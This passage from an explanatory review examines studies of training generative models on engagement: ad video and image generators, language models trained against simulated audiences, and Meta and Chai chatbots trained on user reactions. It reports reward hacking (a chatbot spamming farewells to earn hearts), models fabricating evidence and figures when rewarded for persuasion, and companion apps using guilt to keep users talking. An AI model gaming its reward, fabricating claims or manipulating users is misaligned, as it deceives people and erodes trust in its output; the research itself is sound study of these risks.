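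Other evaluations measured the quality of the adverts rather than how viewers felt about them. In blind comparisons, 20 raters, including engineers, product managers and advertisers, preferred the new system's videos 52.9% of the time and those from a fixed production process 34.4% of the time. Three AI models also scored the videos' quality, with a quarter of the points for persuasive features such as a strong opening hook and an urgent call to action.

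The reported deployment covers only advertising. The shot-list model can work without product information, so Kuaishou could adapt the design to make ordinary entertainment videos, but the paper reports no live test of this.

### Images trained on likes and clicks

Image generators give clearer evidence of what engagement training does, because some teams compared the same generator before and after it. *Behavior Optimized Image Generation* (Khurana, Singla and colleagues, 2023), from Adobe, was one of the earliest attempts. The team collected 168 million tweets from company accounts and selected a sample of very popular ones, which averaged 5,253 likes, and unpopular ones, which averaged three. A language model learned which colours, objects and layouts went with each group, and its predictions were used as the reward for training the image generator.

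The researchers used this reward in reinforcement learning to train Stable Diffusion, which makes a picture by starting with random noise and removing some of it at each step. The average reward rose by about 5% on prompts from popular tweets, whereas simply fine-tuning the generator on popular images lowered it. But the same model supplied the reward and scored the pictures, so the result could partly be reward hacking. In *AdBooster*, Shilova, Dos Santos and colleagues (2023) proposed making a different advert for each user, but they also had no live test. They measured how well each image matched the text of one of 30 invented shopper profiles.

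*Social Reward* (Isajanyan, Shatveryan et al., 2024) measured engagement on Picsart, an image-editing platform, by how often people reused a generated image in their own work, which is less passive than liking it. Using data from 1.5 million users, the paper compared popular and unpopular images made from the same prompt and shown for similar lengths of time. All the images appeared under one Picsart account, so follower numbers could not explain the differences in popularity. Fine-tuning a generator with the resulting reward model produced images that scored better on that model and on other established measures.

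The online marketplace Shopee showed real shoppers product images from a generator trained on predicted clicks. The system, described in *A New Creative Generation Pipeline for Click-Through Rate with Stable Diffusion Model* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), generated new backgrounds but left the product's pixels unchanged, because an unrestricted generator might turn shoes into socks. In each round, it made ten images per product, kept the five with the highest predicted click rates and learned from them. Compared with sellers' original images, click-through rate was 4.2% higher without these rounds, 8.1% higher after five and 10.4% higher after ten. Revenue rose by 9.7% after ten rounds. Some of the gain came from replacing plain backgrounds, but the increase between rounds suggests that optimising for predicted clicks also helped.

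A generated background can misrepresent a product even when the product itself is left untouched. Chen, Feng and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese retailer JD.com, found in *CTR-Driven Advertising Image Generation with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) that a generator trained on clicks could put cosmetics in front of sporty scenes that suit running shoes. Advertising professionals judged that 84.2% of its backgrounds suited the product before this training, but only 59.7% after five passes through the data. The reward model used in the training picked the more-clicked of two images 58.6% of the time, about as often as the one Meta used for AdLlama.

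To correct this, the researchers added training examples in which the background stayed the same and only the product information changed. These trained the generator to assign a successful background a higher probability when given the right product information than when given a different description or a mostly hidden picture. With these examples, 79.8% of backgrounds still suited the product after training.

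In a one-week live test, click training alone raised the click-through rate by 5.7% over the untrained generator, and the corrected version raised it by 7.4%, so keeping the product relevant did not reduce clicks. However, professionals removed mismatched images before shoppers saw them, so the test does not show how shoppers would have reacted to those images.

### TikTok's test of reward training

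ByteDance, TikTok's owner, made a similar before-and-after comparison with video. *AgenticGen* (Bu, Song and colleagues, September 2026) describes a model that chooses how to make an advert and then writes detailed instructions for video generators and editing tools. It might replace the music in an existing video, combine clips, or write a storyboard that copies the narrative pattern of a successful advert.

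To collect fair click data, ByteDance attached 12 generated videos to each product and showed them at random, instead of letting its delivery system favour some of them. The researchers then trained a reward model on each product's best and worst videos. Chance still affected which videos got more clicks, as it had with Meta's adverts, and the reward model picked the more-clicked video in only 61% of new pairs.

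A separate reward model was trained on human comparisons of videos for clickbait, visual defects, coherence and consistency with the product. It agreed with human raters 69.5% of the time but picked the video with more clicks only 53.3% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Human standards and clicks were therefore almost unrelated among these videos, possibly because most of them already met a basic standard.

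Bu and colleagues compared versions trained on each reward with a model trained only to imitate examples. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each version won, according to the two reward models.

| Reward used in reinforcement learning | Wins on predicted clicks | Wins on human standards |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks only | 61.0% | 51.7% |
| Human standards only | 50.8% | 60.2% |
| 60% clicks, 40% human standards | 60.5% | 55.9% |

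Training on clicks barely improved the videos by human standards, whereas it made the backgrounds at JD.com worse. The combined reward kept nearly all the gain in predicted clicks and more than half the gain by human standards. These results probably make the trained versions look better than they are, because the judges had also supplied the rewards.

The live test does not have that problem. The version trained on both rewards had a click-through rate 2.72% higher than the imitation model's, and the share of its clicks that led to a purchase or another result the advertiser wanted was 2.63% higher. Together these imply about 5.4% more such results per impression, so the extra clicks did not come just from people with no interest in buying. "Advertiser value", which weights each result by the advertiser's bid for it, rose by 9.61%. Bu and colleagues suggest this rise was larger because advertisers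 with higher bids supplied better material.

ByteDance's test is stronger evidence for reward training than Kuaishou's, because both versions used the same production system. It does not isolate the effect of clicks, since the trained version also learned from human standards. ByteDance ran the test on reserved traffic, where generated videos did not have to compete in the usual advert ranking, so the gains could differ in normal delivery.

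### Feeds made entirely of AI video

OpenAI's Sora and Meta's Vibes brought AI video to consumer feeds, but there appears to be no public documentation that either company trained its video generator on viewers' reactions. According to OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026), the company could use views, likes, comments and remixes to predict which finished videos a person would like to see and build on. The document does not describe using these signals to train the generator. OpenAI also said it favoured creativity over passive scrolling and let users specify what they wanted to see. Sora has been unavailable since 26 April 2026.

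Meta launched Vibes in September 2025 as a feed of AI videos that people could make, share or remix. In *Introducing Vibes* (2025), Meta promised that the feed would become more personalised over time, which it could achieve through ranking alone, without training the video generator on engagement. By February 2026 Meta was testing a separate Vibes app in Brazil and Mexico, according to Social Media Today's *Meta’s Testing a Standalone AI Video App* (2026). There is no documentation of Meta or OpenAI training a generator on engagement, but they may have done so. Picsart's experiment is the closest documented case outside advertising, but it involved still images.

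Even when engagement is used only to rank videos, it can influence new ones through the people who write the prompts. If a video of a cat playing the piano gets thousands of likes, other users may remix it or ask for something similar, just as publishers wrote more divisive posts when Facebook's ranking favoured such posts.

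## Language models trained to win simulated audiences

Meta tested AdLlama with real advertisers and counted real clicks, but reported no test of whether the adverts were truthful. Researchers without a platform can more easily train a generator on reactions from a simulated audience, meaning a language model prompted to play real people, and then check whether the generator's writing is truthful. Most reinforcement learning for social media posts relies on simulated users, according to *RLNVR* (2025), which proposes learning from real engagement instead.

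El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained small language models to win over simulated shoppers, voters and social media users. Most of the trained models also made more false or harmful statements. Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain?"* traced the title, which names a biblical god associated with child sacrifice, to a 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. He used the name for competition that drives everyone towards a result nobody wants. El and Zou argue that language models could create this kind of competition, because a company profits from a deceptive advert while the public suffers most of the harm.

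### Learning from the winning draft

The experiment used two openly available models with 8 billion parameters each, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the sales task, a model read an Amazon description of an electronic product and wrote a one-paragraph pitch. In the election task, it turned a congressional candidate's biography into a campaign statement. In the social media task, it wrote a post about a CNN or Daily Mail article, aiming for the most likes. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

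For each training item, the model wrote two drafts. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then judged the pair 20 times, playing a different persona each time. The personas were short biographies of characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. Each persona commented on the drafts and had to choose one to buy, vote for or like.

The simpler training method, rejection fine-tuning, throws away the losing draft and trains the model to imitate the winner, including the reasoning it wrote beforehand:

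loss = −log π(winner | source)

As before, π is the model's probability for a text, and the source is the product description, biography or article. The training uses no reward model, and a draft that wins by 11 votes to 9 counts as much as one that wins by 20 to 0.

The second method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict the comments:

loss = −log π(winner | source) − Σᵢ log π(commentᵢ | source, both drafts)

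The sum is over the 20 personas. Votes show only which draft won, but a comment might explain that a shopper found a pitch dull until it mentioned battery life. Each kind of training took only one or two hours on a single graphics processor.

### What counted as harmful

To measure harm, El and Zou had a larger model, GPT-4o, answer a yes-or-no question, which they call a probe, about each test message. The disinformation probe asks whether the message contains any number or quantitative claim that is not in the source. The populism probe asks whether it uses charged phrases such as "take back" and "fight for the people", and another asks whether it encourages dangerous or illegal acts. Despite its name, the misrepresentation probe for sales asks whether the pitch recommends, justifies or minimises unfair or deceptive business practices, not whether it describes the product wrongly.

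The disinformation probe covers much less than its name suggests. It misses invented quotations that contain no numbers, and it flags correct figures that the article omits. In one example, an article about a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, reported at least 78 deaths, and a trained model wrote that 80 people had died. The untrained model had given no death toll. Some of the increase in invented numbers could therefore come from trained models using more numbers. Counting errors per figure would show how much of the increase this explains.

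El and Zou checked 20 messages for each probe by hand. They agreed with GPT-4o on 18 of the 20 for four of the probes, and on 16 for dangerous encouragement. The probes therefore seem to match their definitions fairly well, although 20 messages is a small sample.

### Gains and harms

The first table shows how often the simulated audience preferred the trained model to the untrained one, where 50% would be a tie.

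| Task | Model | Trained on winners | Trained on winners and comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.1% | 50.5% |
| Sales | Llama | 56.3% | 55.9% |
| Elections | Qwen | 52.4% | 53.0% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.2% | 54.9% |
| Social media | Qwen | 55.4% | 57.5% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.8% | 52.4% |

The second shows the percentage of test messages that GPT-4o flagged.

| Probe | Model | Before training | Trained on winners | Trained on winners and comments |
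|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Sales: misrepresentation | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| Elections: disinformation | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Elections: populism | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
| Elections: populism | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
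| Social media: disinformation | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Social media: dangerous encouragement | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
| Social media: dangerous encouragement | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |

Harm rose in nine of the ten rows. The largest relative increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation rose by 188.6%, from 1.66% of posts (17 of 1,024) to 4.79% (49). On the same task, Llama's disinformation fell by 28.9%, from about 80 posts to 57, although Llama also became more popular with the audience.

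#### Mismatched figures in the abstract

El and Zou's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the figures come from two Llama models trained in different ways. The model trained only on winners had the 6.3% sales gain, and its deceptive marketing rose by only 5.7%. The 14.0% rise came from the model that was also trained on comments.

For elections, the abstract reports a 4.9% gain in votes alongside 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populism, but these figures come from different models. The gain comes from Llama trained with comments, while both harms come from Qwen trained on winners alone, which gained 2.4 points. Llama's own increases were 26.2% for disinformation and 8.5% for populism, so the abstract understates the first and overstates the second for that model. All three social media figures come from the same model. The abstract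 that El and Zou presented at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, has the same mismatched election figures.

The abstract also reports gains and harms on different scales. The "6.3% increase in sales" means that personas chose the trained model's pitch 56.3% of the time, 6.3 percentage points above an even split. Total sales could not rise, because every persona had to buy something. The harms are relative increases from low starting rates. In percentage points, Qwen's win rate on social media was 7.5 points above even, and its disinformation rate rose by 3.1 points.

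#### Small counts

Low starting rates also make the percentages unreliable. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is about three extra pitches in 1,024, which could easily be chance. El and Zou averaged three runs of each probe, but this tests only whether GPT-4o answers consistently, not whether another training run or another batch of messages would give the same result.

Qwen's rise from 17 posts to 49 is too large to be sampling noise alone. But treating the two batches as independent samples gives a 95% confidence interval of about 70% to 400% for the increase, so a Language Log reader had reason to mock the "spurious precision" of a figure like 188.6%.

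El and Zou repeated the experiment with personas defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models won by similar or larger margins. Populism and misrepresentation again rose, by averages of 19.3% and 18.0%. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of dangerous behaviour fell by 5.7%.

When Qwen learned from comments, its social media disinformation rose by 77.4% with these personas, much less than the 188.6% rise in the first experiment. The increases differ because the untrained model's rate was 1.66% in the first experiment and 2.70% in the second, while the trained model's rate was about 4.8% in both. The untrained model had not learned from either audience, so the difference in its rates presumably comes from which posts it happened to write. The new audience did change the result when Qwen learned from winners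 alone, and disinformation fell by 11.9%.

### Did the false claims win?

The simulated audience could not catch false claims because it saw only the two drafts, not the source. A post could therefore win votes for including a specific statistic even if the statistic was invented. Training therefore plausibly rewarded invention, but a short calculation suggests that this was not the whole cause.

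Suppose a share *f* of the untrained model's drafts contain an invented number, and such a draft beats one without an invented number with probability *w*. Among the winners, the share with an invented number is

f² + 2f(1 − f)w

With *f* at 1.66% and *w* at 60%, the share among winners is 2.0%. Even if texts with invented numbers won every time, the share would be 3.3%, which is below Qwen's 4.0% after training on winners alone and its 4.8% after training with comments as well. With *f* at the higher rate of 2.70%, those texts would have to win about 90% of the time for the share to reach 4.8%. Training therefore probably changed Qwen's writing more generally, perhaps by making it more vivid and detailed or less closely based on the article.

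El and Zou did not train a comparison copy of Qwen on randomly chosen drafts, which would test whether the audience's preferences caused the increase in invented numbers. If invented numbers became just as common in that copy, the preferences would not be the cause. El and Zou report that gains and harms were strongly correlated in eight of ten cases, but each correlation appears to use only three points: the untrained model and its two trained versions. If both quantities rise after training, three such points will nearly always give a strong correlation.

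Most of the gain came from messages that GPT-4o did not flag for disinformation. The comment-trained Qwen's posts beat the untrained model's 57.5% of the time overall. Even if every flagged post had won, the rest would have won about 55.4% of the time. A company could therefore discard posts with invented numbers and keep most of the advantage, if its checks caught them.

The experiment also provides little evidence about a race between companies, since both drafts in each training pair came from the same model. In a race, one seller's exaggeration would lead a rival to exaggerate more, and the first seller would then respond. El and Zou measured the effect of a single round of selection, but testing a race would take several rounds in which each model trained against the other's latest messages. Immorlica and colleagues' theoretical model of creators covers this kind of competition.

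El and Zou also conclude that current safeguards are fragile, because the models made false claims even though their prompts told them to stay faithful to the source. But every version received that instruction, so the experiment cannot show how many more false claims the models would have made without it. OpenAI applied a different safeguard when El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini through its online service, rejecting the election task but accepting the sales and social media tasks.

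### Simulated readers and real ones

El and Zou later tested some of the sales pitches on people. They showed participants pairs of pitches for 49 products, one by the untrained Llama and one by the version trained with comments, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. After removing two people who failed attention checks, they had 925 choices from 38 participants. The trained model won 520 of them, or 56.2%, close to its 55.9% with simulated shoppers.

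This is good evidence that the pitches became more appealing to people, although it is somewhat weaker than the reported p-value of 0.00016 would normally indicate. The calculation treats all 925 choices as independent, but 19 people judged each pair of pitches. If choices about the same pair had a correlation of 0.1, the test statistic would fall from 3.8 to about 2.3, which is still significant by the usual standard. With a correlation of 0.2, it would fall to 1.8 and no longer be significant.

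The test does not show that people reward deception, because at a rate of 2.6%, 49 pitches would include only one or two that GPT-4o would flag. Similar averages also do not show that people and personas preferred the same pitches.

#### Predicting individual reactions

*World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a simulator predicts individual users' reactions. The team, which included ByteDance researchers, built the simulator by training Qwen3-8B on logs from a Chinese short-video platform. Given a user's reactions to 150 earlier videos, it predicts whether the user will like, share, save, dislike or comment on the next one.

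The simulator's average accuracy was 70.25%, compared with 67.21% for the same model without this training. It predicted likes correctly 67.7% of the time, while always predicting "no like" would have been right about 55% of the time. The improvement over this kind of baseline was much smaller for comments. The simulator was right 65.8% of the time, while always predicting "no comment" would have been right 64% of the time, since users commented on 36% of the test videos.

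The researchers also tested the model on English reviews of books, films and local businesses without further training. It guessed the exact star rating 29–34% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Its film ratings correlated with the real ones at 0.70, so many of its wrong guesses must have been close. Li and colleagues manually checked 200 errors and attributed 48% to randomness or to circumstances missing from the data.

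They then used the simulator to train a smaller model to pick which of four items a user would rate highest. It was right 38–43% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This model chooses existing items rather than writing new ones, so the study provides evidence about how closely a simulator can match people but not about what a generator would learn to write for a simulator. The team did not test the model on live users.

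El and Zou's personas had a few sentences of biography and no record of past behaviour, so they probably predict individuals less well. Training a generator may not require accurate predictions of each person's vote, because random errors tend to cancel across 20 readers. But GPT-4o-mini simulated all 20, so its biases would affect every vote. El and Zou acknowledge that a simulated audience may simply prefer text in its own style.

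Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, propose rewarding a simulator for replies that a language model judge cannot distinguish from the user's own, given that person's history. Most methods instead reward a simulator for reproducing the one reply the user actually gave, although the user could have answered in many ways. A reply can sound like a particular person without revealing what that person would buy, so a simulator trained this way would still need to be tested on whether it predicts people's choices.

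If people let AI assistants shop for them, the audience for a sales pitch will be a language model. El and Zou point out that training a seller's model against simulated shoppers would then match the conditions in which the model works.

### Rewriting posts for retweets

In *Designed to Spread* (2025), Qian, Lei and colleagues based their simulated audience on the past behaviour of real X users. They collected about 12 million posts from people who discussed films or the 2024 Olympics, and trained a network to predict whether one user would retweet or reply to a post shared by another. The network was good at distinguishing cases where a user had interacted with a post from cases where they had not, but this is easier than ranking similar versions of the same post.

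A second network learned how to edit a post to raise its predicted spread. It set six controls, such as emotion, storytelling and practical value, and GPT-4 rewrote the post accordingly. When an edit increased predicted spread, the reward was

reward = √(increase in predicted spread × similarity to the original)

The similarity score compares the embeddings of the two texts and equals 1 if they are identical. The trained system raised predicted spread by 20.7% on 40 posts with low initial scores, compared with 14.0% when GPT-4 simply rewrote them. In a survey of 100 X users, respondents said in 64% of cases that they would rather share the rewritten text.

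The similarity term is meant to preserve the original meaning but has little effect. Removing it raised the gain in predicted spread from 20.7% to 22.0% and lowered average similarity only from 0.951 to 0.947. It is also a poor test of truth, because changing a death toll from 78 to 80 barely changes what a sentence is about. Qian and colleagues did not count false statements, so it is unclear whether their system would have made errors like Qwen's.

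### A prosecutor rewarded for conviction

No independent team appears to have repeated El and Zou's experiment. The closest later study, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), used reinforcement learning to train Qwen models as prosecutors in cases from London's Old Bailey court between 1674 and 1913. Each case had a fixed list of evidence, and any claim with no basis in that list counted as fabricated, not just invented numbers.

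A larger Qwen model played the juror. It heard three arguments and reported the probability that it would convict after each one. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the prosecutor's reward was

reward = final probability of conviction − initial probability

With a stubborn juror who started at 10%, the two main models initially raised the probability by 49 and 37 percentage points. After 100 training steps, both raised it by 86 points, and fabrications rose from about one per case to more than six. In the trial of Francis Smith, who killed a man during a ghost scare in Hammersmith in 1804, one prosecutor asserted that nobody had reported seeing a phantom that night, which the evidence did not support.

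Training against a harder audience led to more fabrication. The smaller model fabricated evidence in nearly all cases after training against the stubborn juror, compared with 73% after training against a neutral juror, who started at 50%. The models also invented more claims when selling houses or giving nutrition advice, which they had not been trained to do.

The researchers then examined which tactics in 8,800 arguments were associated with higher final probabilities, adjusting for the case, the model and the prompt. Fabrication, distortion of real evidence and pressure on the juror to change its belief had some of the strongest associations. Logical argument also had a positive association, so honest tactics could raise the reward too, and the reward did not distinguish them from dishonest ones.

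Some of the fabrication was unintentional. When Wei and colleagues asked the models whether their invented claims were true, the models classified some as real evidence. This happened more often mid-trial than when the models were asked separately. Training also made the models worse at recognising the same fabricated claims, even though the claims they invented became easier for earlier versions to spot.

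This is stronger evidence than El and Zou's that rewarding persuasion can cause fabrication, because the effect was much larger and grew during training. But the same Qwen model both played the juror and counted the fabrications. No human jurors took part, and a person who had read the evidence might have punished a prosecutor for making things up.

### Instructions, penalties and lie detection

Wei and colleagues also tested whether telling a model to behave honestly helps, which El and Zou's design left open. Before reinforcement learning, a prompt that defined acceptable and unacceptable tactics reduced the number of unacceptable ones per case by 6% for the smaller model and 14% for the larger. Fine-tuning on honest arguments written by GPT-5.4-mini, a more capable model, raised those reductions to 45% and 16%. The benefit faded once the models were trained to persuade. In some cases,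 a model correctly listed the prohibited tactics in its reasoning and then used them in its argument.

Subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each kind of unacceptable tactic in a case worked better. If fabricating evidence raised the probability of conviction from 60% to 90%, for example, the penalty would exactly cancel the gain. The penalty reduced unacceptable tactics by 55–72%, most in models that had first learned from GPT-5.4-mini's examples. Models that had not learned from those examples became only 26–27% more persuasive, compared with 76% and 132% for models trained without a penalty.

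The penalty was less effective against distortion and fabrication than against pressure tactics, perhaps partly because it counted kinds of tactic rather than individual claims. A prosecutor that had already invented one piece of evidence could invent five more without losing more reward. Penalising each fabricated claim would fix this, but the model would still have an incentive to find false claims that the judge misses.

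An additional training task taught the models to spot invented evidence with close to 100% accuracy, but they used almost as many unacceptable tactics as before because the reward for persuading the juror had not changed.

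## Meta's chatbot trained on heart reactions

A company that runs a chatbot can train it on the reactions of real users instead of a simulated audience, but it has to choose which reaction to count. Users can write back, ask for a different answer, press a button or return the next day, and a chatbot trained on one of these signals may do badly on the others.

### Replies that keep people talking

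Chai Research runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company used engagement to choose the characters' replies. The chatbot was GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, which the researchers had fine-tuned on novels because training it on ordinary dialogue made it bland. It wrote four possible replies to each message, and a much smaller reward model picked the one to send.

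The researchers trained the reward model on the app's logs, so nobody had to rate replies. They tried versions that predicted whether the user would keep talking, whether the user would accept the reply instead of pressing a button for another one, and whether both would happen. They gave each version to a separate group of new users for 30 days and compared these groups with users whose chatbot had no reward model.

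| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The version that lengthened conversations most did the least to bring people back, so conversation length was a poor proxy even for Chai's commercial goal, although each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points. The paper's abstract links conversations up to 70% longer to the 30% gain in retention, but in this test the version with that gain lengthened conversations by only 16.8%. All the figures are relative, so a 30% gain could mean that 13% of users returned instead of 10%, or 1.3% instead of 1%. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), a follow-up from Chai, still judged chatbots by retention and engagement.

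*Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023) examined the content of replies chosen in a similar way. The study used conversations with Meta's BlenderBot. The chatbot wrote 20 replies at a time, and a classifier chose one. When the classifier predicted whether the person would answer at all, 24.5% of the chosen replies were controversial and 12.5% were unfriendly, compared with 17% and 9% for the ordinary chatbot. When it predicted a joyful answer of at least five words, 8.5% were controversial and 6% were unfriendly.

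These percentages appear to come from about 200 replies per method, so the rise from 17% to 24.5% could be chance. The gap between 24.5% and 8.5% is too large to be chance. An insult can get an answer as easily as a kind remark, just as a provocative post on X can attract replies from people who dislike it. Human judges preferred the replies chosen to get a joyful answer, but not those chosen just to get an answer.

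### Why Meta chose hearts

Meta tried a more clearly positive signal on Meta AI, its general-purpose chatbot. Users can press and hold a reply to add a heart, which they do for about 0.1% of replies. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared hearts with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings by checking which new users were still active 8 to 14 days after they started.

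Users whose share of first-day messages with a heart was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. The researchers adjusted for how much people used the chatbot on the first day. But cheerful people may both give more hearts and come back more often, so the comparison does not establish that users return because the chatbot earned hearts.

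Han and colleagues trained a reward model on one million examples from real conversations, chosen so that 10% had a heart. Each example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the chatbot's reply and a label for whether the reply got a heart. The model, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, learned to predict hearts the same way a feed ranker learns to predict likes.

Given one reply with a heart and one without, the reward model scored the reply with the heart higher 85% of the time. But the two replies usually came from different conversations, so the model could do well by recognising situations in which people give hearts, such as a user saying thank you. AdLlama's reward model could not do this, because it compared texts for the same advert.

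Han and colleagues tested whether using replies from separate conversations was a problem. They took a public set of paired replies and kept one from each pair at random, which lowered the reward model's accuracy by only about 3%. This offers limited reassurance about hearts, because the conversation itself can be the best clue to whether a reply gets one. In the public data, both replies in a pair answered the same prompt, so the prompt alone gave no clue to which was labelled better.

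Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. But Meta had not trained any of those versions directly on hearts, and a score can become less accurate once a chatbot is trained to raise it.

### Three versions in a live test

The researchers trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. For each prompt, the model wrote four replies, and separate reward models scored them for helpfulness, safety and hearts. Training then made the highest-scoring reply more likely, with a KL penalty to limit how far the model changed. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all three versions, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

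Meta then randomly assigned each user to one of the versions and recorded at least a million prompts per version. The helpfulness and safety figures below come from separate tests on fixed prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Messages with a heart | 0.100% | 0.110% | 0.128% |
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
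| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to 280 more hearts per million messages. Its reported 95% confidence interval is roughly 19% to 37%, and the interval for the moderate version's 9.7% gain is 1% to 19%. Both intervals treat every prompt as independent, although one person may send many, so the true uncertainty is larger and the 9.7% gain could be due to chance.

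The gain probably had little effect on retention. Even if the earlier relationship between hearts and retention were entirely causal and applied to the share of all messages that got a heart, a rise of 0.028 percentage points would increase the odds that a new user stayed by only about 0.02%. Han and colleagues published no retention results for the three versions.

Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one, but these percentages are hard to interpret because the scale has no natural zero. The helpfulness model learned from pairs of replies, using the same kind of formula as AdLlama's reward model, so a gap in scores can be converted into a win rate. The aggressive version's gap of 0.25 points means that a typical baseline reply would beat a typical aggressive one about 56% of the time, compared with about 52% against the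 moderate version. Han and colleagues write that training on hearts maintained helpfulness and safety, which is a fairer description of the moderate version than of the aggressive one.

Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. The replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, but their average length changed by no more than 2%. Hearts may be the least reliable sign of whether a reply helped in conversations like these. Someone asking whether to leave a partner may give a heart to a comforting reply even if a less welcome one would have been more useful.

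### Why the chatbot kept saying goodbye

People often added a heart as they left a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The reward model learned this association and gave high scores to warm farewells, so training made farewells more common. Hearts on farewells had mostly marked the end of a good conversation, but the chatbot could say goodbye without having had one.

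In one published example, a user sent gibberish several times and the aggressive version answered each message with another goodbye. When a returning user greeted the chatbot, the baseline asked how the user was, while the moderate version, whose reply scored higher, said it had been nice chatting and wished the user a wonderful day. Both versions trained on hearts ended their replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline did.

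This is reward hacking, but the word "bye" can explain only a small part of the extra hearts. Suppose every added farewell was twice as likely as an average message to get a heart. Raising the share of messages with "bye" from 0.72% to 2.8% would then increase hearts by about 2%, while the actual increase was 28%. The forced farewells probably got fewer hearts than that, since people had less reason to appreciate them. Most of the gain must have come from other changes, such as the warmer tone or closing remarks that did not use the word.

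The heart reward did not penalise replies that led users to leave early, because training scored one reply at a time. The live test also measured hearts per message, which can rise while the total number of hearts falls. For example, if 1,000 conversations have ten replies each and 0.1% of the replies get a heart, users give ten hearts. If the rate rises to 0.128% but the conversations shrink to seven replies, they give about nine. Han and colleagues do not report how long conversations lasted, so it is unclear whether this happened.

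A company that trains a chatbot on engagement may therefore end up with one that people use less. Han and colleagues recognised that the hack could affect long-term engagement. Critics of such training usually expect chatbots to keep people talking, and De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found apps that sell companionship trying to do so. They sent 200 farewells to each of six apps after short conversations. On five of the apps, an average of 37% of the replies used guilt, curiosity or other pressure to make the user stay. Chai had the lowest rate of the five, at 13.5%, and the sixth app, designed for wellbeing, had none.

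In an experiment on 1,161 adults, the most effective of these appeals was the chatbot saying that it wanted to add one more thing. People who received it stayed an average of 98 seconds after saying goodbye, compared with 16 seconds after an ordinary farewell. Enjoyment did not explain the extra time. Among people who sent at least one more message after any appeal, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

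The audit does not establish that the companies trained their chatbots to do this, because the behaviour could also come from the characters' instructions or from fiction in the models' training data. But a reward model like Chai's, which predicts whether the user will write back, would give such an appeal a high score. A reward for heart reactions favours letting users leave, which may suit them only once they have finished talking.

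### Refusals and false answers

The reward model also gave low scores to some correct refusals, because people rarely give a heart to a reply that turns them down, even when the request is dangerous. Han and colleagues tried to remove such examples from the training data with a small safety classifier, but this barely helped. They kept the examples and relied on the separate safety reward to counteract them.

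Despite the safety reward, violations rose from 11.4% to almost 13% in both versions trained on hearts, while wrongful refusals of harmless requests changed little. The paper does not give the number of test prompts, so part of the rise could be due to chance, but an increase is consistent with the bias in the reward model.

The reward model was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. Users gave some hearts to factual answers, but they chose answers that seemed correct to them. A user who asks when a treaty was signed usually does not know the date, so they are as likely to thank the chatbot for a confident wrong answer as for the right one. Han and colleagues concluded that hearts were probably useful only for improving tone and style, and that Meta should check accuracy separately before releasing a new version.

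The researchers also suggest combining the rewards differently, so that hearts are rewarded only when a reply is also helpful enough. In their experiment, each reward had its own set of prompts, so a reply to a prompt from the hearts set did not need a good helpfulness score.

For example, if a user says hello, a friendly question might have a helpfulness score of 1.6 and a 2% predicted chance of a heart, while a farewell might have a score of 0.5 and a 5% chance. A chatbot choosing only by predicted hearts would pick the farewell, but a minimum helpfulness score of 1.2 would rule it out. If the user had just said goodbye, the same farewell might score 1.5 and be acceptable. Han and colleagues did not test this constraint, which resembles the minimum standards in Kuaishou's advert generator. Its effectiveness would depend on how well the helpfulness model recognises bad replies.

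### Keeping user signals out of reinforcement learning

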